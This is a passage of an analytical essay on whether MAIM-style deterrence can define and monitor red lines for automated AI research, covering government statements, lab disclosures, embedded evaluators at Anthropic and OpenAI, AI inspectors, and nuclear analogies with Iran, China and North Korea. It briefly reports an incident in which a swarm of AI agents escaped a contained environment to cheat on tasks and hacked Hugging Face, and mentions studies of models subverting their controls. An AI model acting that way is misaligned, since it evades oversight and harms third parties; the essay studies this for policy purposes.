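that is, when it thinks the probability is above 15 percent. It does not need a precise definition for that. But if it attacked every project that looked just over 15 percent likely to be a bid, about 17 of every 20 victims would be harmless. Developers of ordinary AI would then lose the assurance that Schelling thought every threat needs. The vagueness that a rival can live with is more than the developer can.

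How exact a threshold must be therefore depends on what follows from crossing it. If the consequence is a meeting or a demand for data, a false alarm does little harm and a crude number is good enough. One former company researcher told Field and colleagues that red lines are "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy". States could rely on that trustworthiness for the first steps of escalation. They might agree that a doubled pace of progress or a fully automated research team obliges a government to explain itself, and leave sabotage to a judgment about the whole case. Such a scheme would catch the laboratory that is 99 percent automated early, even if it kept a token human approver. The hardest decision, whether to sabotage, would remain as vague as before, though by then each side would know more about the other's reasons.

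### What governments have written

Few public statements define the line. The Global Call for AI Red Lines, in *Former Heads of State, Nobel Laureates, and Thought Leaders Urge International Agreement* (2025), asked governments to agree on "do-not-cross" limits by the end of 2026 but left them to choose the limits. Fiona Jackson (2025), in *Over 200 Leaders Demand Binding Global AI Rules Before It's Too Late*, gives the examples of bans on using AI to launch nuclear weapons or conduct mass surveillance. These are limits on how AI is used, and it is easier to tell whether an AI launched a missile than whether it did most of the research on its successor.

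Calls to restrict automated research tend to leave the term undefined. *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race* (2026) reports that Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, wants every country to halt work on the most dangerous capabilities, "in particular recursive self-improvement". In *We must pressure AI companies to immediately limit the use of recursive self improvement*, his colleague Brakel (2026) cites a similar plea from Volker Türk, the United Nations human rights chief, to limit the use of recursive self-improvement until research has made it safe. A company could agree with both calls but deny that they apply to it, because a person still approves its training runs.

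In September 2026, 22 leaders, including those of Germany, Canada, Australia and the European Commission, signed *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), which the President of Finland's office published. The statement comes closest to the idea of a line. The leaders want United Nations members to explore an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed". Crossing a threshold would lead to a meeting, so the thresholds could be fairly rough, but the statement does not define them. Its general principle is that AI must remain under human "direction, oversight and control", and the 99 percent laboratory could point to its approver as evidence of all three.

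Britain's proposal is similar so far. On November 30 the prime minister, Andy Burnham, warned that AI might soon improve itself without human direction, and called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control. According to the Prime Minister's Office, he wants a "Manchester Compact" to cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. A threshold could fit under those headings, but they do not include one. Disclosure might be the most useful of them, because every definition that covers the 99 percent laboratory depends on facts that only the laboratory has.

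Neither the United States nor China signed the September call. That same week, President Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI, as Aguirre's institute notes. If the proposed institution wrote down a threshold, the two countries most likely to threaten each other over it would not have agreed to be bound by it.

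## Whether a rival could see the last stage coming

To learn how far a company has automated its research, a foreign government could try to observe the company's buildings and chips, what the chips are doing, and what the resulting models can do. Satellites and purchase records reveal a good deal about the buildings and chips. But full automation is a change in how a company uses its chips and in what its models can do, and most of the evidence about both stays inside the company.

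### From buildings to models

A large datacenter covers acres, draws a lot of power and gives off heat, so a rival can roughly estimate how many chips a company has. But the rival can't tell from this what the chips are used for, because companies use the same clusters to serve customers, train models and run automated researchers.

Suppose a company has a million AI chips and uses 600,000 of them to serve customers. One night it moves 100,000 of those to research. If each copy of a model needs eight chips, the company can now run 12,500 more automated researchers, which exceeds the 10,000 that Hendrycks and colleagues imagine. The site draws about the same power as the day before. The company has a sixth less computing power to sell, but if its revenue is growing severalfold a year, the loss may not show in its next accounts.

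Someone who could monitor the chips would do somewhat better. Training requires thousands of chips to exchange results constantly, while each copy of a finished model needs only a few chips. Traffic between chips might therefore distinguish training from other uses. But an automated researcher is itself a finished model, and its chip activity looks much like that of a model helping a customer write code. To tell the two apart, an observer would have to read the work or trace where the results go.

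Outsiders can easily test a model's abilities once the developer releases it. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists tests of the Chinese models DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 done without DeepSeek's help, and METR published its R1 results within two months of the model's release. A Chinese agency could buy access to American models and test them the same way. But in June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*. Such an order makes the models harder to misuse or copy, but it also removes a rival's easiest way to check what they can do.

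### False alarms and missed breakthroughs

In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), published in AI Frontiers, the political scientist Jason Ross Arnold argues that MAIM could fail if states can't observe each other's AI projects well enough. (Hendrycks edits the magazine.) Arnold expects both false alarms and missed breakthroughs. In his example of a false alarm, the United States sees China stockpiling advanced chips and prepares to sabotage what it takes to be a superintelligence bid, but China is only setting up a national cloud-computing service. In his example of a missed breakthrough, American spies overlook a powerful new model design and China reaches superintelligence first. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to distinguish dangerous projects from consumer services, but Arnold doubts that either country could do so accurately and in time.

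One reason a rival might miss the last stage is that governments may be tracking the wrong things. The MAIM proposal emphasizes computing power, chips and datacenters, though it also mentions what developers' scientists are doing. Arnold would add algorithms, model designs, more efficient use of data, talent and energy. His evidence is DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, which took far less money and infrastructure to develop than leading American models. Senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said they were surprised. This was a failure of observation, but R1 only brought DeepSeek closer to the American companies, and anyone could examine it after its release. A company that had begun a recursion would have less reason to release its best model.

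Progress may also be too fast for intelligence agencies to track. A government that suspects a breakthrough can wait for better information or attack, and it will lean towards attacking if it fears domination more than retaliation. Its rival knows this and may decide to strike first. Arnold's spiral can therefore begin when neither side is close to superintelligence, as long as each thinks the other might believe its rival is close. He worries most about a takeoff lasting minutes, hours or days, which is much faster than the year or more that Chan and colleagues derived. With a year to watch, governments would have less reason to strike on a first suspicion.

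A rival would also have many places to watch. Arnold counts at least a dozen American laboratories working on frontier models and several more in allied European countries, some with many sites. He thinks China has the easier task, because American laboratories have lax security, while leading Chinese firms have close ties to a state that faces few limits on surveillance at home. The United States can still learn something from the models that Chinese companies publish openly. The number of sites probably matters less for detecting a recursion than for detecting a clever idea, because few companies have enough chips to run AI researchers in huge numbers.

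Finally, the spying could cause a crisis. An agent who reads a laboratory's messages to learn how far it has automated its research can also copy its methods, and the laboratory cannot tell which he came for. Each side will respond with more secrecy. Arnold also expects governments to spread false information to look further behind than they are, which would be a rational way to avoid sabotage.

A rough calculation shows how the two kinds of error trade off. Suppose a rival watches 20 large AI projects, one of which is a superintelligence bid. Its spies flag a real bid 90 percent of the time, and wrongly flag an ordinary project 10 percent of the time. On average they flag 0.9 real bids and 1.9 ordinary projects, so the chance that a flagged project is a bid is

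0.9 / (0.9 + 1.9) ≈ 32 percent.

With the invented losses used earlier, the rival does better to attack whenever this chance is above 15 percent. It would therefore attack, and about two times in three it would hit an ordinary project. If it waits for a second report, as reliable as the first and independent of it, the chance rises to

0.9² / (0.9² + 19 × 0.1²) = 81 percent.

But the rival now misses 19 percent of real bids instead of 10 percent, and it loses time waiting for the second report. In practice, two reports often rely on the same source, and then the second adds little.

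### Whether MAIM makes poor visibility worse

In reply to Arnold, Hendrycks and Khoja agree that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs make conflict more likely, but they blame the race to superintelligence rather than MAIM. Without MAIM, the American government would still fear a Chinese breakthrough it could not see, and might still attack too early. MAIM at least offers inspections, talks about what each side will tolerate, and an escalation ladder that starts with mild sabotage. If the first response is mild, a false alarm might spoil an innocent company's training run instead of destroying its datacenter.

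That is a good argument for MAIM over an uncontrolled race, but a weaker one for the claim that MAIM deters, because a developer who expects to go unnoticed has little to fear. MAIM also gives developers a new reason to hide their progress. Anthropic can now impress investors by publishing a high figure for Claude's share of its research. If a high figure invited sabotage, the company would do better to publish a low one, or none. Hendrycks and Khoja point out that protecting a project against sabotage is expensive and looks hostile, but leaving a number out of a report costs nothing and draws little attention.

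### What companies and their staff reveal

For now the companies are so open that a foreign government can learn without spying that people in the industry think AI will soon improve itself. Martin recounts in *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* that in September 2026 the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, among others, called for a slowdown as AI approached the point of improving itself without human oversight. Days earlier Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic researcher, had warned that AI could kill all of humanity by the end of the decade, and Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science, had echoed him.

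Accidents can also show rivals what a lab's AI can do. That summer, a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke out of a contained environment to cheat on their assigned tasks, and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Two nonprofits, METR and Redwood Research, wrote a report on the incident. Foreign analysts could learn a good deal from it about the agents' abilities, but they can't count on accidents happening at the right time.

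A company's public statements can also leave out some of what it knows. In the public version of its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic said that AI had sped up research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two and it considered it plausible that the true figure was higher. The public wording wasn't false, but it would have left a foreign analyst more confident than Anthropic was that the speedup was below two. METR, which had read the private version, suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

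Even friendly experts who follow the companies closely underestimated the speedup. Mowshowitz notes that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration before it assessed Anthropic, and that the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. METR's estimate from inside the company was about 2 times. Mowshowitz was not surprised, and Anthropic had published an estimate of at least 1.5 times about six weeks before METR's report. An intelligence agency could have used that public estimate, but it would have had to decide whether to believe a company that might exaggerate to sell shares.

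### Evaluators inside the companies

Outside evaluators now see some of what the public can't. In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a team from METR employee-like access. Anthropic and other companies had pledged in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence to work with independent evaluators. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that the METR team has six members and that Anthropic cannot veto their conclusions. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) adds that they work in Anthropic's offices on its equipment, and that Anthropic can require them to redact certain sensitive findings.

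These are much better terms than evaluators had before. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have stopped them from publishing anything, though it made no redactions.

METR's assessment of research automation at Anthropic shows how much evaluators can learn with deep access. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time people at the company for eleven weeks. METR held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on computing power, headcount and the use of AI. Its estimate of the speedup still ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how it analyzed the benchmark scores. METR says that Anthropic's own researchers are also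 quite uncertain about how to interpret much of the evidence. A rival with better spies would still face this uncertainty, because Anthropic itself has no exact figure.

METR may tell readers when Anthropic has redacted something and whether METR's conclusions depend on it. But Anthropic redacted most of the best evidence, so a foreign government gets little more than the conclusions and would have to trust an American nonprofit on a question that might decide its survival.

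OpenAI's evaluators have less access. Sam Altman promised them "employee level" access in September, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the program as much more restrictive. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four organizations: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Six staff from Apollo, a nonprofit, will spend four months inside OpenAI studying whether models try to subvert the controls on themselves or their successors, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Under the terms quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), they cannot publish what employees tell them unless OpenAI formally attests to it or they can establish it independently, though they can say so if OpenAI declines to attest.

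Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a pilot in which Transluce's staff will have six weeks with a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, and can read the models' raw reasoning. The restriction that matters most to a rival is that they may not publish results about internal-only models. Their full findings go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. OpenAI decides whether to grant any further access they ask for, though Transluce will report what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.

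As OpenAI and the evaluators describe them, the four assessments cover alignment, safeguards and monitoring, and none is meant to measure how much of OpenAI's research is done by AI. A recursion could begin during the pilot without any evaluator being assigned to look for it, and the models most likely to run it are the ones Transluce can't write about. These arrangements also cover only American companies, so Washington can't use them to monitor a Chinese laboratory.

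Unreleased models are a rival's largest blind spot. Peter Wildeford, whom Mowshowitz quotes, says that companies run their models with about 10,000 times as much computing power as the public does. A rival that tests the public version learns about an older model running with far less computing power.

METR's review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report shows why it matters whether a model has been released. METR found the company's evidence inadequate but agreed that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research, partly because nobody had publicly reported the model automating any key field. That reasoning makes sense for a model with many outside users, but the lack of public reports would be almost no evidence if only the developer had the model.

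### What an inspection would have to tell apart

Human inspectors from a rival country would learn the secrets that Anthropic redacts from METR's reports. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore suggest AI inspectors, which would examine code and commands inside the datacenter and report only whether the site was complying with an agreed rule. Hendrycks and Khoja also mention location verification, which would confirm where chips are but not what they are doing.

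Location checks and an AI inspector could work together. Suppose location checks show that a site has a million chips, but the inspector reads all the job records and finds work for only 900,000. Either 100,000 chips were idle, which the site's power use might help confirm, or someone has left jobs out of the records. Without a reliable count of the chips, the inspector could not know that anything was missing.

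Even with complete records, the inspector would have to make hard distinctions. It would have to tell a customer's coding agent from the company's own automated researcher, even when both are copies of the same model, and a small experiment from a step in training a successor. These are mostly questions of fact that good records could settle. But the inspector would also have to decide whether a person had directed the research or merely approved it, which is the definitional problem again, and more access would not solve it. If the rule required only human approval, the inspector would correctly report that the 99 percent laboratory was complying.

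If the inspector reported a violation but gave only its verdict, the rival would have to decide whether to escalate without seeing the evidence. The host would also worry that the inspector might smuggle secrets out, and the rival would worry that the host had tampered with it. The two governments could build and check the inspector together, but nobody has a reliable way to rule out hidden behavior in a trained model. Arnold objects that MAIM shouldn't rely on tools that don't exist and might arrive only after AI has passed the critical thresholds. Hendrycks and Khoja replied a month later that research since their strategy appeared had given an "early yet promising picture" of how states could carry out such checks.

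### Threats that need transparency

Even if monitoring tools worked, a government would have to agree to admit them. Abecassis argues that threatening sabotage to win inspections is circular, because a rival would already need inspections to monitor the red line. He doesn't think spying solves this, since foreign agents would have to interpret what developers believe about abilities that the developers themselves struggle to predict. In his essay for MIRI, he proposes threatening ordinary AI projects or unrelated targets instead, but admits that this seems unprecedented. He also warns that transparency won by coercion would need the utmost scrutiny before anyone could trust it.

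Hendrycks and Khoja reply that deterrence can start with spying and grow into verification. This breaks the circle if early threats can rest on suspicion. In the example with 20 projects, quite ordinary evidence from spies could raise suspicion to 32 percent, which would be enough to make a threat believable. The rival could then demand an inspection before taking harsher action.

What the rival learns from a refusal depends on how often innocent governments refuse. Suppose that a government making a real bid always turns the inspectors away. If innocent ones do so half the time, a refusal raises the rival's suspicion from 32 percent to

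0.9 / (0.9 + 1.9 × 0.5) ≈ 49 percent.

If innocent governments refuse inspection only one time in ten, a refusal raises the rival's estimate that a government is guilty from 32 percent to about 83 percent. If they always refuse, the estimate stays at 32 percent. An inspection method that revealed only whether a government was complying would therefore help even before anyone used it, because an innocent government could no longer refuse on the grounds that it was protecting its companies' secrets.

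## How states have responded to rivals' gradual approach to a weapon

No government has admitted to sabotaging a rival's AI project, so the best evidence on whether states act against gradual threats comes from nuclear weapons programs. These programs take years, much of the work has civilian uses, and stronger rivals have had to decide at each stage whether to attack. Iran's program is the closest parallel to AI, because Iran could describe nearly all of its enrichment as work on nuclear energy.

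### How enrichment approaches a bomb

Natural uranium contains 0.7 percent uranium-235, the form that sustains a chain reaction. Most power reactors need 3 to 5 percent, and bombs generally use about 90. The centrifuges that raise this share can make either reactor fuel or bomb material. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty protects the peaceful use of nuclear energy, and Iran maintains that this covers enrichment. A country can therefore do most of the enrichment work for a bomb under a civilian program, much as an AI company could come close to automating its research by improving a programming product.

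Natural uranium has about 141 atoms in total for each atom of uranium-235. At 20 percent enrichment there are five, and at 90 percent there are 1.1. Centrifuges must therefore remove about 140 atoms to reach 90 percent, and they have already removed about 136 of them by 20 percent.

Engineers measure the effort in units of separative work. Turning *F* kilograms of feed into *P* kilograms of product and *W* kilograms of waste takes

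*P*·V(*p*) + *W*·V(*w*) − *F*·V(*f*),

where *p*, *w* and *f* are the shares of uranium-235 in each, and V(*x*) = (2*x* − 1) ln(*x*/(1 − *x*)). If the waste contains 0.3 percent, one kilogram of 90 percent uranium takes about 193 units from natural uranium. Starting from 20 percent, with leftovers at the natural level, it takes about 16. A country with enough 20 percent uranium has therefore done 92 percent of the work.

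Breakout time is how long a country would need to make enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb from its existing stocks and centrifuges. The table shows breakout times for a hypothetical plant that can perform 5,000 separative work units a year and must produce 25 kilograms of uranium enriched to 90 percent.

| Starting material | Ordinary use | Share of the work already done | Breakout time |
|---|---|---|---|
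| Natural uranium, 0.7% | Raw material | 0% | 352 days |
| 3.67% | Power reactors | 73% | 96 days |
| 20% | Research reactors | 92% | 28 days |
| 60% | Very few civilian uses | 98% | 7 days |

To make enough material for a bomb, the plant must also start with about 750 kilograms of uranium enriched to 3.67 percent, but only 38 kilograms if it is enriched to 60 percent. Building the bomb itself would take months or longer.

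### Iran's steps and its rivals' red lines

Iran began enriching uranium to about 20 percent in 2010, saying that a research reactor in Tehran needed the fuel. In September 2012 Benjamin Netanyahu, Israel's prime minister, held up a cartoon of a bomb at the United Nations and drew a red line across it. The line marked the point at which Iran would have enough 20 percent uranium to enrich further for a bomb, which analysts put at about 240 kilograms. Iran kept producing the material but stayed below that amount by converting some of it into a form less convenient to enrich. This is fairly good evidence that a numerical line can restrain a state, although Iran also wanted sanctions relief.

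The United States set a later red line for Iran than Israel did. President Obama promised to stop Iran from getting a nuclear weapon, which left room for Iran to become able to make one. The two close allies therefore disagreed about when to attack, even though they were watching the same centrifuges.

The 2015 nuclear deal limited Iran to enriching uranium to 3.67 percent and stockpiling 300 kilograms of it, which lengthened Iran's breakout time from two or three months to about a year. President Trump withdrew from the deal in 2018. Iran then broke the limits one at a time, enriching to 4.5 percent in July 2019, 20 percent in January 2021 and 60 percent that April. By May 2022 it had well over the amount Netanyahu had set as his limit, plus 43 kilograms at 60 percent, about enough for one bomb if enriched further. No state bombed the enrichment plants until 2025.

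Iran's rivals used sabotage throughout this period. Besides the Stuxnet worm, there were explosions at nuclear sites and killings of scientists. In April 2021 an explosion cut the power to Natanz, Iran's main enrichment plant. Iran blamed Israel and announced two days later that it would enrich to 60 percent. Under MAIM, mild sabotage is supposed to show a state that it has gone too far, but Iran responded to this attack by raising its enrichment level. It may have already wanted to do so and used the attack as an excuse.

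### The strikes of 2025 and their aftermath

Israel attacked Iran on June 13, 2025, and the United States joined nine days later. At the time, Iran had about ten times as much uranium enriched to 60 percent as it had in May 2022. Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to American preemption of Iran's nuclear program. The comparison supports their argument in one respect, because advancing in small steps did not protect Iran indefinitely.

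But Iran crossed no new enrichment level that would explain when Israel attacked. In March the American intelligence agencies had told Congress that Iran was not building a weapon. Israel said it had evidence of secret weapons work, so it may have thought the danger had risen suddenly. Israel also had much less to lose by attacking, because over the previous year it had badly weakened Hezbollah, Iran's ally in Lebanon, and destroyed much of Iran's air defense. In the earlier ten-step example, a rival tolerated steps that each harmed it by 10 because attacking would have harmed it by 15. If attacking would harm it by only 8, the same rival attacks at the next step, even if that step is no larger than the others. Small steps therefore protect a developer only while attacking would harm the rival more than the next step would.

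The strikes destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to have been operating, according to *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026). But Iran has not let inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) back into the bombed sites or said what happened to its highly enriched uranium. The agency estimates that Iran had 440.9 kilograms enriched to 60 percent on the day the war began, according to *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified* (EconoTimes, 2026). Inspectors should normally check such material every month, but they now can't say how much there is or where it is, or confirm that all enrichment has stopped.

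Inspectors know even less about another enrichment plant at Isfahan, which Iran declared shortly before the war. They were due to visit on the day the strikes began. Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026) reports that the agency still does not know the plant's exact location or whether it contains nuclear material.

The United States and Israel attacked again in February 2026 and killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. A preliminary agreement that June called for Iran to at least dilute its enriched uranium (Associated Press, *US and Iran sign initial deal to end war*, 2026). But in November, Iran told the IAEA it could not discuss inspections while the American president was threatening its nuclear sites.

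Iran's case is a bad precedent for MAIM's proposal to use threats to obtain inspections. Xinhua's *Iran says improved cooperation with IAEA unlikely under current circumstances* (2026) notes that Iran suspended cooperation with the agency under a law enacted the month after the first strikes. Iran may be using the threats as a pretext, and a new deal could still bring the inspectors back. But the attacks have left its rivals with less information than before. If an attack on a datacenter led the owner to expel inspectors and hide its remaining chips, the attacker would also have less information.

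### What made enrichment measurable

Regulators chose 20 percent as the boundary between low and high enrichment, although uranium does not change abruptly at that level. Governments could still use it as a line because concentration and weight are physical quantities, and inspectors took samples, installed cameras and reported the results every few months. The figures also kept their meaning over time, since a kilogram of 60 percent uranium needs the same amount of further enrichment next year as it does today, even if better centrifuges can do it sooner.

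Training computation is the closest equivalent in AI, but the same amount of it produces a more capable system as algorithms improve. Time horizons (the length of tasks AI can complete) and the share of research that AI does are closer to what rivals fear, but harder to measure. A government can't calculate a breakout time for superintelligence from any of these figures, because nobody knows how much research remains or how quickly returns to that research will diminish.

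The METR staff who work inside Anthropic are the closest equivalent in AI to nuclear inspectors. But Anthropic invited them, and no treaty entitles foreign governments to their findings.

Better measurement would make it easier to agree on a line for AI, but not necessarily to enforce it. Iran's rivals had figures accurate to the kilogram, yet Iran raised its uranium enrichment from the nuclear deal's limit to 60 percent in under two years without a military response.

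### China and North Korea

The United States considered attacking China's nuclear program before China tested its first bomb, according to William Burr and Jeffrey Richelson's *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (2000), a history based on declassified documents. President Kennedy feared that a Chinese bomb would transform the balance of power in Asia. His officials studied air strikes, covert sabotage and raids by agents from Taiwan. In July 1963 Kennedy had his envoy in Moscow find out whether the Soviet Union would act against the program or accept American action, but Nikita Khrushchev was not interested.

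The State Department's planners concluded in 1964 that a small Chinese arsenal would not change the military balance enough to justify the risks of an attack. They also doubted that the United States could find every important site. In September President Johnson and his advisers decided against an unprovoked strike, and China tested a bomb on October 16.

American intelligence had seen China preparing the test site but expected the test after the end of the year, partly because analysts misjudged China's supply of bomb material. The error probably made little difference, because Johnson's advisers had already decided that they would rather let a test happen than attack.

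Gradual progress explains little of Washington's decision to hold back, since the coming test gave it a clear threshold. Washington held back because it came to think it could live with a Chinese bomb, and a government watching a rival's AI project might likewise decide it could live with the result. But the State Department's planners were counting on America's enormous nuclear superiority, so a government that expected superintelligence to neutralise its nuclear weapons would find that conclusion harder to reach.

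North Korea advanced over a longer period, in both small and large steps. In 1994 it unloaded fuel from its reactor at Yongbyon that contained enough plutonium for several bombs. The Clinton administration considered bombing the site but feared a war in which North Korean artillery would hit Seoul. It negotiated a freeze instead, and inspectors monitored the reactor for eight years. American officials then accused North Korea of working secretly on uranium enrichment, a second route to a bomb, which the inspectors at Yongbyon could not detect. A limit on one method of building superintelligence could likewise push a developer towards another.

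The freeze collapsed at the end of 2002. North Korea expelled the inspectors, left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and extracted the plutonium. In May 2003 President Bush said that the United States would not tolerate nuclear weapons in North Korea. When North Korea tested one in October 2006, he warned it not to transfer nuclear weapons or material. The United States had moved its line from possessing nuclear weapons to transferring them, much like Schelling's example of an America that gives up California and then tries to defend Texas.

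Throughout North Korea's nuclear program, Seoul was within range of its artillery, and that threat alone might have been enough to prevent an attack. Spreading the steps over twelve years may also have helped, since negotiations always seemed to offer an alternative to war. Uncertainty about when North Korea had gone too far does not explain why it escaped attack, because expelling inspectors and testing a bomb are conspicuous acts.

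### The power-grid comparison

Hendrycks and Khoja give an example of a vague red line that has held. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. They have not said exactly how destructive the attack would have to be, and no rival has used a cyberattack to take down the American power grid.

Rivals might have left the US grid alone because they couldn't bring it down or had no reason to. Russia has shown that such attacks are possible. In December 2015 its hackers cut off power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine for several hours, and a year later they caused another blackout in Kyiv. Deterrence could explain why Russia attacked the grid in Ukraine, which had no nuclear weapons, but not the one in the United States. But Russia was also fighting Ukraine, so it had more reason to attack the grid there.

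The vague threat has been less successful at deterring preparations for an attack. In February 2024 American agencies reported that hackers working for the Chinese government had entered the networks of energy, water and transport companies, and had kept access to some of them for at least five years. The agencies believed the hackers were preparing to disrupt these services in a crisis. No single intrusion caused a blackout or warranted nuclear retaliation. Gradual progress in AI is much more like these preparations than like a blackout.

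An attack on the grid is also easier to deter than AI research. In peacetime a blackout would gain China very little, whereas better AI earns money and strengthens the armed forces long before it becomes superintelligence. A country might approach superintelligence unintentionally by improving commercial products, but it would not cause a nationwide blackout abroad by accident, and the victim would notice at once. The example supports Hendrycks and Khoja's claim that a deterrent threat need not be precise, but it does not show that such a threat can stop a rival from approaching the line in small steps.

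### When analysts expect an attack over AI

Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND argue in *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025) that MAIM's threat is not credible, because neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. Mazarr repeats their main arguments in a later essay in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. The attackers of Iran had far fewer essential sites to hit. But a rival might not need to destroy every AI-related target. In reply to similar objections, Delaney argues that computing power is still very centralized and that MAIM would start with cyberattacks instead of missiles.

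Rehman and colleagues also doubt that intelligence about a rival's AI program would ever be good enough to justify starting a war, partly because AI development has no obvious threshold for attack. Waiting for better evidence is dangerous, since a rival that reached superintelligence in the meantime could prevent the attack. They therefore expect a MAIM standoff to make governments paranoid and produce a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

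Mazarr's later essay is more reassuring about gradual progress. He expects superintelligence to come through many small steps, at different times in different fields, and thinks leaders who see this will be less tempted to attack. This view can be reconciled with the warning about a hair trigger if the danger comes from MAIM itself. Under MAIM, a government that sees no decisive moment must still keep asking whether its rival has seen one, whereas without MAIM it could relax. Mazarr accepts that the calm could end if a single profound threshold made one side fear strategic defeat, or if leaders merely believed that this was about to happen.

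A more systematic account comes from Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a RAND working paper. They consider three scenarios and judge the probability of war low in all. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, quotes the four things that matter most in their framework:

1. the expected shift in the balance of power;
2. how well an attack would work;
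3. what it would cost;
4. whether leaders think that conflict with the rival is inevitable anyway.

The danger is greatest if leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and a decisive military advantage, especially if they also expect the change to be fast and the first country's lead to last. The slow adoption that Narayanan and Kapoor predict would reduce the danger.

The nuclear cases fit this framework reasonably well. Johnson's advisers came to expect only a small shift in power from a Chinese bomb. The expected harm from a war protected North Korea, and a fall in the expected harm from a war with Iran helps to explain when Israel attacked. Gradual progress would mainly affect the shift in power, by making it slower or harder to see. It would not protect a developer if rivals could attack effectively with little harm to themselves.

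*Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, the published version of the working paper, finds an attack relatively more likely when a state wants to preserve a monopoly on AGI than when it wants to prevent one. A state preserving a monopoly would be the leader, whereas the usual picture of MAIM has China sabotaging an American project to stop the United States from getting ahead. Israel, widely thought to be the only nuclear-armed state in the Middle East, was the leader when it attacked Iran. If China were three months behind the United States in AI, Washington would have about three months to decide whether to keep its monopoly by force.

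Rendall and colleagues also find it hard to imagine the United States or China attacking a nuclear-armed rival over apparently harmless work, and add that policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. They make an exception if a rival's AI was evidently undergoing an intelligence explosion. The United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and it or China might take the same risk to avoid a decisive disadvantage.

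Beliefs therefore matter as much as AI progress, which puts people who warn about AI in a difficult position. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, observes that telling leaders how powerful AI may become could make them more willing to attack. But keeping them ignorant would leave them unprepared for the danger of losing control of AI.

RAND's analysts mostly recommend making attacks less useful. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) want the American AI industry to be able to survive an attack and keep operating. Burdette and Demelash suggest dispersed, hardened datacenters with spare capacity. This approach is nearly the opposite of MAIM, which depends on each side's projects staying vulnerable. If hardening worked, a rival would have less reason to strike early but would also lose its means of stopping a project that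 was about to produce superintelligence.

### How far the nuclear cases apply

Three nuclear programs are too few to establish a rule, and they differ in most of the ways that matter to an attacker. Gradual progress delayed an attack on Iran but didn't prevent it. It may have helped prevent an attack on North Korea, and it had little to do with the decision not to attack China. None of the three had tested a nuclear weapon when its rivals were considering whether to stop it. The United States and China both have large nuclear arsenals, so attacking either one's AI projects would be much riskier than attacking any of these programs.

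AI could also advance much faster than a nuclear program. Israel waited three years before striking after Iran had enough 60 percent enriched uranium for a bomb, and Iran's stock grew about tenfold in that time. If a state waited that long while a rival's AI research ran at ten times its old speed, the rival would make as much progress as it would have made in thirty years at the old pace.
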